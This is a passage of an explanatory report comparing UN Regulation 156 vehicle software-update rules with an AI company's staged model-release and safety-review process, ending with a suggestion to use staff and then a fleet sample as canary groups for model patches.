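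*UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects the vehicle's existing approval, for example because earlier test results no longer cover the changed vehicle, but doesn't require fresh approval for every update. For each update, the manufacturer must record the purpose, the systems affected, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. It must also tell the user what will change. If an update could be unsafe while the vehicle is moving, the vehicle must not be drivable during installation.

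If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, as Zastrow (2021) explains in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*. This requirement covers failed installations but not a model that installs correctly and then drives badly, so the manufacturer needs its own monitoring and rollback plan for that case.

The UN forum responsible for the rules has adopted a first series of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a 2026 proposal to align the official guidance with those amendments. Another proposal would let manufacturers seek separate software approvals for new vehicles and for those already on the road, which would formally recognise one kind of mixed fleet.

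Under both systems, whether an update needs approval depends on what it could change, and a small file size doesn't exempt it. A 26-byte patch to a vehicle's braking system could therefore need approval, while a much larger update to its maps might not.

AI companies also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages of releasing a model. The company first trains and tests the model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get access. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The model's own behaviour and the controls in the surrounding system matter more once employees or customers give it wider access.

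A developer could use the same steps for patches, with its staff as the first canary group. Staff are easy to reach and can report faults in detail. But they are few, and they may not use the model the way customers do, so even if they report no faults for a week, the developer still needs a canary group drawn from the fleet.
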